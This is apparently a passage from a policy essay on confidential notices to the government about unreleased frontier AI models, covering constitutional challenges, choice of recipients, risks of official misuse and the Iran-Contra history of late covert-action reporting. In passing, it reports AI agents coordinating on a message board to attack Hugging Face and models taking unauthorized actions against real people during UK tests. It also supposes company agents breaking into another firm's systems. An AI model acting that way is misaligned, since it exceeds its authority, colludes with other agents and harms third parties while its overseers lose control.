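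The present administration has shown that a president can also restrict AI models without a reporting rule. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that an order of June 2 disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, and OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The center, a liberal think tank, objects that the government did this without explicit authority from Congress and mostly in secret. It wants a statute with mandatory disclosures and a right to go to court. Its complaint is about Trump, but the Biden order had a related weakness, since companies' duties depended on who was president. Section 3093, by contrast, has bound every president since 1991.

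### Compelled speech

The First Amendment restricts the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and this is the most serious legal threat to a notice. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that a court might apply:

- **Strict scrutiny.** The law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Few laws pass.
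- **Intermediate scrutiny.** This applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and demand no more than necessary.
- ***Zauderer* review.** Named after a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertising, this also applies to commercial speech. It allows the government to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures that reasonably relate to its interest and are not unduly burdensome. Most laws pass.

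A required confidential filing should be easier to defend under the First Amendment than a required public statement, since the company does not have to tell its customers anything. Two federal appeals courts have reasoned roughly this way. In *United States v. Sindel* (1995), the Eighth Circuit rejected a challenge to a tax form for reporting large cash payments because the form did not require anyone to spread a message publicly. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), the D.C. Circuit upheld a requirement that investment managers report their holdings to the government, applying a test about as lenient as the one in *Zauderer*.

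The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, where most of the leading AI companies are based, is less predictable. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), it applied strict scrutiny to a California law that made online businesses report to the state on how their services might harm children. It ruled against the reporting requirement even though the reports were confidential.

A year later, the Ninth Circuit decided *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the most useful case for anyone drafting an AI notice. An Oregon law requires drug makers to report to a state agency when they raise the price of certain drugs by 10% or more, and to explain why. The court upheld the reporting requirement 2–1. It distinguished the law in *NetChoice*, which had forced companies to give opinions on a fraught political question, because Oregon's law required information about the companies'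 own products. The majority also saw "compelling reasons" against starting from strict scrutiny whenever a law requires a report to the government, because thousands of ordinary laws require such reports. But it did not adopt this as a rule, since Oregon would have won either way.

That hesitation matters for undisclosed models. If strict scrutiny is the starting point, a government usually avoids it by showing that its law regulates commercial speech. The Ninth Circuit put Oregon's reports in that category because they gave economic facts about drugs that people could already buy. Nobody can buy an undisclosed model, and no customer sees a confidential notice. A company could therefore argue that its notice is not commercial speech and deserves the strongest protection, even though a public warning about a model on sale would get less. The majority thought it would be "odd" for a report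 to an agency to face a harder test than an advertisement, but it left the possibility open.

The government would reply that tax returns are not advertising either, and nobody thinks they need to pass strict scrutiny. It could add that preventing cyberattacks is a compelling interest, and that requiring a few pages for a few officials is about as narrow as a disclosure law can be. The government seems to have the better argument, at least for the factual parts of a notice.

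The dissent in the Oregon case suggests which parts those are. Judge Carlos Bea would have struck down the duty to explain price rises, but accepted the duties to report a drug's name, price, revenue and time on the market. By the same reasoning, a company would have trouble objecting to questions about how many employees use a model, what it can access and how it scored on tests. The entry "Strongest reason for concern" in the invented Tarrowby notice is more open to challenge because it requires a judgment. It would probably survive, since the judgment is about the company's own product and not a political controversy, but Congress should say expressly that the rest of the notice stands if a court removes that entry. In Oregon, the drug makers had argued about only one item, but the trial judge struck down the whole list of required facts, ruling that the state had not raised the issue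 in time.

Because a notice needs no approval, it also avoids a legal challenge that licensing would invite. Mark and Scher expect developers to challenge any system of approval before release as a prior restraint, a rule that stops speech before it happens, although they think a well-designed system would survive.

### The xAI lawsuit

The first big test of an AI disclosure law concerns a public statement. California's AB 2013 requires developers to post a summary of the data they used to train any generative AI system available in the state. xAI sued on December 29, 2025, and asked for an order blocking the law while the case continued. In its motion, xAI argued that the law violates the First Amendment, the Fifth Amendment's protection of property, and the rule that a law must be clear enough to follow.

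On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to block AB 2013, California's AI training data law (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). He treated the law as requiring disclosure directly to the public, not a report to the government, and found that it probably regulated commercial speech because it helped people choose between AI products. He applied intermediate scrutiny. He also wrote that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of eventually winning its free speech claim, since it was too early to tell whether the law required more disclosure than necessary.

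xAI appealed, and the two sides filed their main briefs between May and July. California called the required summaries "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). That defense would be hard to borrow for a secret model. Even a complete victory for California might therefore do little for a notice about internal deployment.

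The Oregon case may matter more. The drug makers have asked the Supreme Court to hear it, and SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day* (2026) lists their first question as whether intermediate scrutiny is the right test for a government reporting requirement like Oregon's. The Supreme Court's docket for *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Sean O'Day* (2026) shows that xAI filed a brief in March. Law360's *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law* reports that in June the justices asked the federal government whether they should take the case. A ruling for the drug makers could endanger the quarterly summaries in California and New York, as well as any federal notice.

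xAI complained that AB 2013 never defines "dataset", but Judge Bernal observed that the company used the word throughout its own complaint without difficulty. That gives legislators some reassurance about the clarity of their laws. However, the California and New York laws also use "extensively", which has no such settled meaning among engineers, so a company facing a fine could make a better case against that term.

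### Trade secrets

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it, and the Supreme Court decided in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a trade secret can be property. Monsanto had given the government data on its pesticides. Whether publishing the data amounted to a taking depended mainly on what protection the law guaranteed the data when the company submitted it.

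This approach favors a confidential notice, because information shared with only a few officials is still secret. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, observes that laws that send information to regulators and limit its release carry less risk than laws that make it public. Even Oregon's law, which lets the state publish trade secrets when the public interest requires it, survived a challenge. All three judges rejected the claim that every use of this power would be a taking. The state had never used the power, although by May 2020 drug makers had claimed 4,865 trade secrets in 1,112 reports.

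xAI failed on this point for a simpler reason. It described in general terms how valuable training data could be, but did not identify any secret of its own that the law would expose. A developer could be much more specific about an unreleased model, so a challenge to a law that published notices would be stronger.

By the same principle, if a statute promises confidentiality, companies will have good reason to rely on it, and publishing their notices later could require the government to compensate them. Congress should therefore decide at the outset whether a regulator may ever release a notice, for instance after a serious accident, and write any exception into the law. The drug makers' second question to the Supreme Court is whether companies in heavily regulated industries can expect their trade secrets to stay protected at all, so the justices may change the rules on this point too.

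### Self-incrimination

A notice might also reveal a crime. Suppose a company's agents break into another firm's systems, and the chief executive has to sign an update saying so. It is settled law that the company itself could not refuse to file by claiming a right against self-incrimination. The Supreme Court has held since *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that corporations have no such right, and in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974) it rejected the banks' own self-incrimination claim against a financial reporting law.

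The person signing the notice has a right against self-incrimination, but it would rarely excuse them from filing. In *Marchetti v. United States* (1968), the Court protected a gambler who had refused to register with the tax authorities, because nearly everyone who had to register was breaking some law. In *California v. Byers* (1971), it upheld a duty on drivers to stop after an accident and give their names, because driving is lawful and most accidents involve no crime. Training and using an AI model is also lawful, so the duty to file an ordinary notice looks much more like the driver's duty than the gambler's.

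Compelling an incident report is difficult when the executive who would file it may be personally guilty, for example because they ordered staff to switch off a safeguard. *United States v. Kordel* (1970) suggests a solution, because it requires a company whose officers would incriminate themselves by answering the government's questions to appoint someone who can answer without that risk. A statute should therefore put the duty to file on the company and allow a substitute to sign the report.

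The substitute signer might know less, and the regulator would lose the signature it most wanted. Congress could instead forbid prosecutors to use a truthful notice against the person who signed it. That would encourage candor but could make a guilty executive harder to convict. Neither solution would protect someone who lied in a notice, because the right to stay silent does not cover false statements.

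### Federal law against state law

Federal law overrides conflicting state law, but Congress has not yet passed a frontier AI law that could conflict with SB 53 or RAISE. A president cannot override either law by order alone. In December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but neither the government nor any developer appears to have sued over SB 53 or RAISE. xAI's second lawsuit, filed in April 2026, challenges Colorado's AI Act, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *xAI Takes AI Transparency Fight to 9th Circuit* (2026).

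Without a federal AI law, a challenger would have to find some other conflict. In Oregon, the drug makers argued that federal trade secret law overrode the state's reporting law, but the trial judge rejected this. They also argued that Oregon was interfering with interstate commerce, and the judge ruled for neither side on that claim. That argument has been weaker since *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs even though nearly all the farms were in other states.

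Congress could settle the matter at any time. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would have required large developers to disclose catastrophic risks while barring states for three years from "targeting the development of AI models", as Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported. Much internal use is for building the next model, so a court could well read that wording to cover the quarterly summaries. The best argument for such a ban is that a secret is safer with one government than with several, but the strongest objection is that only the states have binding rules now.

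## Who should receive the notices, and could they keep them secret?

The best main recipient would be a federal regulator with its own engineers, as long as a small bipartisan group outside the executive branch could read the same notices. Without engineers, the government might not understand what a company had filed. If the bipartisan group couldn't read the notices, the administration in power would have private knowledge of some of the country's most powerful software, and nobody outside it would know enough to object to how officials used that knowledge.

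### What secrecy protects

Competitors and thieves would want to read a notice. A rival who read the invented Tarrowby filing would learn how far T-7 had moved ahead of the company's public models, and could bring forward its own launch. A thief would learn that engineers review only 10% of changes outside the training code, which would help the thief plan how to get a change past them unnoticed.

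Executive Order 14409 calls for confidentiality when companies submit models for federal testing. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*, a law firm's guide for developers, calls such protections critical for companies that want to stop information about their models from spreading, for example through public records requests. A federal regulator could probably resist such requests under existing law, because the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) exempts confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court read that exemption broadly, to cover at least information that a company normally keeps private and gives the government under an assurance of privacy.

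Secrecy also makes people more willing to admit mistakes. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have sent confidential reports of their own near misses to NASA, which removes identifying details and publishes the lessons. They report to NASA because, unlike the Federal Aviation Administration, it can't punish them. Only part of this would carry over to AI, because there are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess which company had filed an unnamed report, and a regulator couldn't follow up a notice without knowing who sent it.

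Showing the notices to a few officials would add little to the risk that a model's existence leaks, because many people already know about it. Tarrowby lets 340 employees use T-7. Suppose each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing the model in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reveals it is then 1 − 0.999³⁴⁰, or about 29%. Eight officials with the same odds would raise that by about half a percentage point, and 40 would raise it by about three. The rate is a guess, and an official who leaked the full notice could do more damage than an engineer who mentioned T-7 to a friend, since most of those employees would not know how the company monitors them.

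### What secrecy costs

Outside experts cannot correct a document they never see. On August 26, 2026, OpenAI published a 37-page report on the break-in at Hugging Face, and the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis the same day. Working from about 1,300 transcripts, they found that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on the improvised message board and some 700 had joined the attack. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, is suing the government over its unpublished testing rules, and its *Complaint* (2026) cites these reports as examples of how the field learns from prompt disclosure.

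They are better evidence for publishing after an accident than for publishing every notice. OpenAI had invited METR and Redwood to investigate, and a regulator could likewise invite experts to read a notice in confidence.

But a confidential review can't reach people who don't know they have relevant information. Hugging Face's investigators guessed wrongly about what kind of model had attacked the company. If they had known a developer was testing an unreleased model's hacking skills that month, they could have checked whether that model was responsible.

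Limited disclosure can also give the discloser political cover. When President George W. Bush defended the National Security Agency's warrantless surveillance in December 2005, he pointed out that his administration had briefed congressional leaders more than a dozen times. After an accident, an AI company could similarly say that the regulator had known about the model for months.

### The Gang of Eight and the Gang of Four

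Some of the leaders whom Bush's officials had briefed said they could do very little with what they heard.

The Gang of Eight began as a compromise. After President Carter's secret hostage rescue attempt, Senator Birch Bayh suggested telling a smaller group, "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know". The Congressional Research Service found that the sponsors expected the eight leaders to decide when to inform the full committees, under procedures the committees would write. The committees' rules do not appear to contain such procedures. Congressional participants said the executive branch had insisted on whatever procedures did exist.

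For sensitive intelligence work that is not covert action, administrations have briefed an even smaller group, the Gang of Four: the chairs and senior minority members of the two intelligence committees. No statute provides for this practice. According to the Congressional Research Service, these briefings are usually oral, with no written record or note-taking.

Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, attended a briefing on the surveillance program on July 17, 2003. The program collected intelligence and was not a covert action, so it needed no finding. Rockefeller handwrote a letter to Vice President Dick Cheney the same day. He said that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult staff or counsel, so he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". He kept a copy in a sealed envelope in the committee's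 secure offices and released it in December 2005, after The New York Times had revealed the program.

Senator Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, replied that senators have significant tools for influencing the executive branch and that "feigning helplessness" is not one of them. Representative Jane Harman, the senior Democrat on the House committee, sided with Rockefeller and complained in a January 2006 letter to Bush that members at such briefings could not take notes, consult their lawyers or discuss the matter with committee colleagues. Other critics have said that administrations overuse restricted briefings and sometimes give members no chance to approve or disapprove of a program.

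Defenders answer that members can still raise concerns with the president and congressional leaders, and try to cut off funding. Roberts was right that Rockefeller could have done more than write a letter. But a member has to understand a program before deciding to fight it, and a notice about an AI model would be at least as technical as a briefing on surveillance.

The limits on consultation come from custom. No statute restricts how the chairs and senior minority members share what they hear with their committees, or sets rules for access by cleared staff. In 2009 the House Intelligence Committee voted to let the committees, rather than the president, decide how to limit briefings. The White House threatened a veto, and Congress settled for smaller changes. A law on AI notices should therefore give recipients explicit rights to keep a copy, take notes, discuss the notice with one another,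 and consult a cleared engineer and a lawyer.

It is hard to tell how well the restricted system has worked. In 2013 the Congressional Research Service listed basic questions that the public record did not answer, including whether the eight leaders had ever decided to inform the full committees.

### Who leaks

The executive branch's main argument for small briefings is that Congress leaks. Oliver North, a former White House aide, made that argument to the Iran-Contra committees in 1987, citing the disclosure of details about the interception of a plane carrying the hijackers of the cruise ship *Achille Lauro*. Newsweek then revealed that North had been one of its sources for those details.

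The largest known leaks since then have come from people with executive branch clearances, including Chelsea Manning, Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira. In Congress, James Wolfe, the Senate Intelligence Committee's longtime security director, pleaded guilty in 2018 to lying to the FBI about his contacts with reporters, although prosecutors did not charge him with disclosing classified information. These cases don't prove that a typical member of Congress is more discreet than a typical official, because far more people in the executive branch hold clearances, and it would produce more leaks even if each person were equally careful.

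The AI secrets that have come out in 2026 follow no clear pattern. Anthropic accidentally exposed its draft material about Mythos Preview, the text of a Commerce Department order leaked, and Politico obtained a bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. A company that refused to file notices because governments leak would need to show that it has a better record of keeping secrets.

### The White House's unpublished testing rules

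The Trump administration finished its voluntary framework for testing frontier models by the August deadline but decided not to publish it. The executive order classified the hacking tests and the threshold for deciding which models they cover, but not the framework itself. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quoted an official who said the government would not "broadcast" material to everyone just because it was unclassified.

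Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that a firm without a briefing might have to decide whether to join without seeing the rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in a post on X, which Fortune quoted, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Tucker's (2026) Government Executive article, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, noted that the process could influence how companies develop and use advanced AI even while many details stayed confidential.

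CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10. Protect Democracy had sued for it under FOIA nine days earlier. The government soon produced 132 pages, but Marcus found nearly everything of interest blacked out (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). On October 30, the government withheld another 30 records in full. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes the government's letter and index and says the records include the seven-page framework and 28 messages naming the "trusted partners" allowed early access to a model.

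The government has a reasonable case for withholding the messages, since it says the names came from confidential customer lists. Its case for withholding the framework is weaker. One of the exemptions it cited protects classified national security information, which seems inconsistent with the official's remark in August unless someone classified the document later.

Most of the critics object to secret rules, and few want companies' secrets published. Protect Democracy expressly did not ask for the classified tests or thresholds. The covert action system already has public rules for secret findings, since anyone can read section 3093. An AI law could likewise make public what triggers a notice, the form, the list of recipients and the regulator's powers, while keeping each completed notice confidential.

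Foreign experts have also lost access. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) relayed a Politico report that the White House wanted to review new models first to make sure US systems were secure. A short delay makes sense if a model can find flaws in those systems, but American officials may miss what the British would have found. Fortune reported that in tests in July, the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorized actions by two American models against real people and organizations. But the institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off key safeguards, so the tests also show that every additional tester can cause an accident.

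An allied government that received only a notice could not cause that kind of accident. It could learn that a model with strong hacking skills existed and prepare its defenses without getting the model or the details of its safeguards.

### Choosing a recipient

The table compares four possible recipients. The ratings are judgments, since none of the four has handled a notice like this.

| Recipient | Ability to judge a notice | Main weakness |
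|---|---|---|
| Federal regulator with technical staff | High | Pressure from the White House |
| Small cleared body from both parties | Good, if it can hire experts | Depends on who can remove its members |
| Congressional committees | Limited without expert staff | More readers, and members can reveal secrets in debate |
| State office | Limited for now | Several copies, and few staff with federal clearances |

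The obvious regulator to receive the notices is the Commerce Department's AI testing center, long known as CAISI, because its staff already evaluate frontier models. However, its independence is doubtful. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cited a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the center, now renamed to include "Super Intelligence", had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Representative Lori Trahan has argued, according to Fortune, that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned", but the center's place in a civilian department has not been enough to ensure this.

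A board whose members hold security clearances could oversee the regulator. The closest precedent is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which has five seats, no more than three of which can go to one party. In 2014 it reviewed classified material and published a critical report on the National Security Agency's bulk collection of phone records. This suggests a small board can review secrets and still tell the public something useful. But in January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving one member and no quorum.

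Congress could protect a new body better by letting the leaders of both parties appoint its members, as they do for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. The Constitution would prevent such a body from enforcing the law, but it could still read notices, question the regulator and warn Congress. It would need at least one engineer of its own, or its members, like Rockefeller, would be unable to fully evaluate what they were told.

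Congressional committees have more authority but less time. The two intelligence committees have roughly 40 members between them, who know more about espionage than machine learning. A federal employee who reveals a trade secret without authority can go to prison, but the Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in debate. Senator Mike Gravel relied on that protection in 1971 when he read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee hearing. A company might reasonably worry that a member would reveal its secrets this way, though the same protection would let a member expose a serious abuse.

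A state office is the only recipient that exists today. California already accepts confidential summaries, and its law exempts them from public records requests. A state is also outside the president's control, which matters if a company fears retaliation from the federal government. The main drawback is that a state office may be unable to receive classified test results. Keeping copies in more places would also give spies more targets, so state offices make more sense as a substitute for a federal recipient than as an addition to one.

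A split design would avoid relying on any one recipient. The regulator and the cleared body would get the full notice on the same day, and the committees would learn which company had filed it and roughly what it concerned. Section 3093(g) does something similar for findings limited to the Gang of Eight. The arrangement works only if a committee can ask for more, and the cleared body should be able to grant such a request without the regulator's permission.

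### How officials could misuse a notice

Officials who learn about a powerful model may want to use it, keep it from others or help a favored company get it first. The America First Policy Institute expects agencies that defend computer networks to want more than a description of a model. Agencies that attack networks would be just as interested. The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to give government orders priority. A covert CIA operation that used the model would need its own finding.

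An intelligence agency that received details of unknown software flaws might prefer to leave them unfixed and exploit them. A notice should therefore report how many such flaws a model has found, as Tarrowby's does, without describing them. The company should send the details to the software's makers.

The administration has also shown that it can restrict a model quickly. According to Protect Democracy, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes in June to comply with the order that led the company to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. "Trusted partners" were the first to regain access to Mythos 5, but the government has not published their names or the criteria for selecting them. In July, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cited a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI would need government approval for their lists of early users. A White House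 official denied that the government approves releases and called participation voluntary.

These events are evidence that officials can pick winners, but not that they have done so corruptly. Protect Democracy is more suspicious of the administration, which it accuses in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) of having retaliated against AI companies that set limits on the use of their technology. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, makes an argument that does not depend on who is president. It warns that any regulatory choke point "will inevitably become a tool of political power" for a later administration.

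A notice gives officials less power to block a deployment than a license does, because the company doesn't have to wait for an answer. But secrecy creates a new danger, because officials could act without the public noticing. Customers around the world knew within hours that Fable 5 had gone offline. If an order had stopped an undisclosed model, only the company and the government would have known, and the company might have been afraid to complain.

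Congress could reduce this danger by requiring the regulator to send the cleared body, within a day or two, a copy of every order or request for access that follows a notice, with its legal basis. It could also bar agencies from using notices to award contracts or choose trusted partners. That ban would be hard to enforce on its own, because an official who has read a notice can't forget it and could easily find another reason for the same decision.

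Each notice should have a detailed log of who reads it, like the logs the White House framework reportedly requires of who uses a submitted model. The cleared body should hold the log so that it can check whether the official who signed an order, or lobbied for one, had read the notice first. Giving each reader a copy with slightly different wording would also make a leak easier to trace.

The log could also help catch a more ordinary abuse, trading stocks on information from the notices. Protect Democracy notes that two leading AI companies were reportedly preparing stock offerings that could be among the largest in history. Knowing about an unreleased model could be worth a great deal to an investor. Federal law already forbids members of Congress and executive branch employees to trade on confidential information from their work, but the simplest precaution is to bar anyone who owns shares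 in an AI developer or its main suppliers from reading the notices.

Delayed publication would bring back some of the outside scrutiny. Publishing should be easier for AI than for covert action, where a disclosed name can endanger someone decades later. If undisclosed models are only about two months ahead of public ones, most test scores in a notice will have little commercial value after a year. The regulator could publish each notice one year after filing, leaving out unfixed software flaws and safeguards still in use. Any longer delay should require agreement from at least one member of each party on the cleared body.

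## What happens when notices come late or not at all?

A late notice can still give a regulator useful information if its dates are true, but a late approval is more dangerous because it makes a decision look properly authorized when it wasn't. Congress learned to separate the two after the Iran-Contra affair of 1985 and 1986, when officials in President Reagan's White House secretly sold missiles to Iran and used some of the profits to support the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The law that followed was strict about late approvals but set no deadline for late reports.

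### Iran-Contra in order

In the summer of 1985 Israel proposed selling American-made missiles to Iran to win the release of seven American hostages in Lebanon. Reagan agreed. Israel shipped 504 anti-tank missiles in August and September, and the captors freed one hostage. The Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair (1987) concluded that Reagan did not sign a finding for this operation or tell Congress about it.

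In November Israel sent 18 Hawk anti-aircraft missiles, and this time a company secretly owned by the CIA helped deliver them. The agency's deputy director, John McMahon, wanted a finding to cover what the CIA had already done, so its general counsel, Stanley Sporkin, drafted one. John Poindexter, the new national security adviser, presented it on December 5 to Reagan, who signed it.

According to *Iran-Contra Affair* (1987), the committees' full report, Poindexter testified that this finding mattered mainly because it was retroactive. The only purpose it gave for the sales was trading arms for hostages. Contrary to normal practice, nobody made a copy, and the signed original went into a White House safe. Two days later Reagan debated further sales with his senior advisers, but McMahon and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger recalled that neither the November shipment nor the new finding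 came up.

Further sales required another finding. A CIA lawyer's first draft contained the usual instruction to report the operation to the intelligence committees. Sporkin bracketed that instruction and added an alternative, which told the CIA director not to report until the president said otherwise, so that Reagan would have to choose between them. Oliver North, the White House aide running the operation, then showed Sporkin a version with only the alternative. According to *Iran-Contra Affair*, Reagan signed a draft on January 6, 1986, without realizing that Poindexter had brought it only for discussion. He signed the final version on January 17. The Los Angeles Times (1987) printed the text, which instructed the CIA director to "refrain from reporting this Finding to the Congress".

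Congress learned of the sales from the press. The Lebanese magazine Ash Shiraa revealed them on November 3, 1986, 290 days after the January 17 finding, according to the Levin Center's *The Iran-Contra Affair* (2022). Nine days later, Reagan and his advisers briefed four congressional leaders. Poindexter falsely told them that there had been "no transfer of material" before the January finding, according to *Edwin Meese III*, a chapter in the final report of the Independent Counsel who investigated the affair.

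On November 21 Attorney General Edwin Meese told Poindexter that his staff wanted to look at the files. That afternoon Poindexter tore up the December finding. *Paul B. Thompson*, another chapter of the prosecutor's report, quotes his explanation: "I thought it was politically embarrassing." The finding was supposed to protect the CIA, but it had become proof that the White House knew about the November shipment. Investigators learned that Poindexter had destroyed it when he testified under immunity in May 1987. By then the CIA had given them its own draft of the finding.

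The operation to support the contras never had a finding, and officials repeatedly denied to Congress that it existed. It also used money that Congress had not provided, so the usual controls on spending failed.

The Iran-Contra committees thought that if Reagan had reported the Iran sales, the intelligence committees would probably have joined Weinberger and Secretary of State George Shultz in objecting. That is likely, but their objections might not have stopped the sales, since Reagan had already overruled both men.

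### The opinion on "timely" notice

The law in force in 1986 already let a president withhold prior notice if he later informed the intelligence committees "in a timely fashion". Meese asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel whether Reagan's silence had met that standard. The office's head, Charles Cooper, answered on December 17 in *The President's Compliance with the "Timely Notification" Requirement of Section 501(b)* (1986), which concluded that the phrase left the president "virtually unfettered discretion" over when to tell Congress.

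Cooper argued that secret negotiations and intelligence operations are central to the president's constitutional authority over foreign affairs. He concluded that a vague law touching on this authority should leave the president as much freedom as its words allow. He added that disclosure halfway through an operation can do as much damage as disclosure beforehand, so permission to withhold prior notice would be meaningless if the president had to report before the operation was over. He also argued that several operations might be so closely connected that they formed one undertaking, in which case the president would not have to report the first arms sale while officials were still planning the next.

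Cooper had a point about the wording. In *Intelligence Oversight Act of 1988* (1988), a report on a later bill, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence admitted that Congress had left some ambiguity in the 1980 law to reach agreement with the executive branch. Most committee members had also reportedly understood why President Carter kept his hostage rescue attempt from them. But that was a single mission, while the Iran sales went on for more than a year.

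Cooper's own opinion contains the best evidence against his conclusion. He quoted Senator Walter Huddleston, who managed the 1980 bill on the Senate floor. Huddleston said that a president might claim constitutional authority to withhold prior notice, but "would not be able to claim the identical authority to withhold timely notice". Cooper used the remark about prior notice to argue for a narrow reading of the remark about timely notice.

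The opinion's origins also weaken it. Like the December finding, this legal justification for the secrecy came after the decision it was meant to justify. The Independent Counsel found that Meese first asked Cooper for research on November 7, four days after the story broke. When Reagan said on television on November 13 that no laws had been broken, Cooper told the White House counsel that he had been working on the question for "about a day". Cooper acknowledged in a footnote that he had written the opinion under urgent time pressure and had not tried to analyze every argument on both sides. His summary of the facts left out the November 1985 shipment.

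### What Congress changed

The Iran-Contra committees recommended a fixed 48-hour limit for telling Congress about any covert action. They pointed out that the law would have no purpose if notice after the operation counted as timely. The Senate intelligence committee voted 13 to 2 to approve a bill containing this limit.

Reagan's administration accepted most of the bill's other reforms but opposed the limit. It had issued its own directive, under which a White House planning group would reconsider every ten days whether to keep delaying notice. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence objected that the group could keep extending the delay forever. The committee also had little faith in internal directives, which a later president could change without warning. Reagan's chief of staff, Donald Regan, had told the committee that he knew nothing about the directive on covert actions in force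 during the Iran sales.

The 1988 bill never became law. In May 1989, Rostow (1989) told the national security adviser in *Response to Senator Cohen on 48 Hour Notification and Covert Action* that William Barr, Cooper's successor, had drafted a letter interpreting the 1986 opinion more narrowly. Under that interpretation, a president could withhold notice in extraordinary circumstances, such as a risk to human life, but only until those circumstances ended. President George H. W. Bush then offered the committees a compromise in a letter (White House, 1989). He expected to give prior notice in almost all cases and otherwise to notify them "within a few days". He said that if he waited longer, he would be relying on his constitutional powers.

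Congress passed a new covert action law in 1990, but Bush refused to sign it. He objected mainly because the bill's definition of covert action included a US request that a foreign government or private citizen carry one out. He argued that this would make diplomats afraid to hold sensitive conversations. Congress dropped the language about requests, and Bush signed a revised version on August 14, 1991. Most of its rules, now in section 3093 of the U.S. Code, address something that went wrong in Iran-Contra.

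| What happened in 1985 and 1986 | Rule since 1991 |
|---|---|
| Reagan approved the first sales without signing a finding | A finding must be in writing. In an emergency, officials have 48 hours to turn a record of the decision into a finding |
| The December finding approved a shipment that had already arrived | A finding cannot approve anything that has already occurred, apart from that emergency exception |
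| Poindexter destroyed the only signed original | The chairs of both intelligence committees receive a signed copy |
| Israel and a private network carried out the sales | A finding must state whether the president expects outside parties to take a significant part |
| Weinberger warned that the sales would break the law on arms exports | A finding cannot authorize a violation of any federal statute |
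| Congress learned about the sales from the press | The president must inform the committees "in a timely fashion" |

The ban on retroactive approval ruled out ratification, an idea from commercial law. If an employee signs a contract without permission, the employer can approve it later, and the law treats the contract as valid from the start. This is convenient in business, where the main question is whether the company is bound. The Iran-Contra committees argued that ratification makes no sense for a finding, because a finding is meant to make the president decide before anyone acts.

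The 1991 law still set no deadline in days for telling Congress. In their report on the final text, the House and Senate negotiators took "timely" to mean "within a few days", Bush's own phrase. But they conceded that no statute could stop a president from claiming a constitutional right to wait longer. Bush preserved that claim in his signing statement, writing that the law could not reduce his authority to withhold information whose disclosure might harm national security or foreign relations. Neither side has had to test its position in court.

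### Late notice since 1991

No retroactive finding seems to have come to light since the ban, but findings are secret, so this is weak evidence that the ban works. The evidence about late reports is better, and it suggests that they continued.

In September 2001, President George W. Bush signed a covert action authorization that let the CIA capture and detain suspected terrorists. The CIA briefed the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee on its harsh interrogation methods in September 2002, after it had already used them. Most other members learned of the methods in September 2006, on the day Bush publicly acknowledged the interrogation program. The original authorization was on time, but the committee's 2014 report on the program found that the document did not mention interrogation.

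Another case surfaced in June 2009, when CIA director Leon Panetta learned that the agency had been running a counterterrorism program for nearly eight years without telling Congress. Press reports described it as a plan to send teams to kill or capture leaders of al-Qaeda. Panetta canceled it and briefed both intelligence committees the next day. The program's defenders said the CIA had nothing to report because the program had never become operational. Panetta's briefing gave the committees something to investigate, though it did not excuse the earlier silence.

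Since 2010, a president deciding whether an undertaking is significant enough to report has had to consider whether it requires wider authority for "research, development, or operations". This makes it harder to argue that a program still in preparation can never be significant enough to report.

The best-known disputes over notice in 2025 and early 2026 concerned military operations, which come under different rules, so they are not evidence of how findings are handled. Senior Democrats on the intelligence committees complained that they had not heard in advance about the June 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites. In January 2026 the administration told Congress about the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, only once it was under way.

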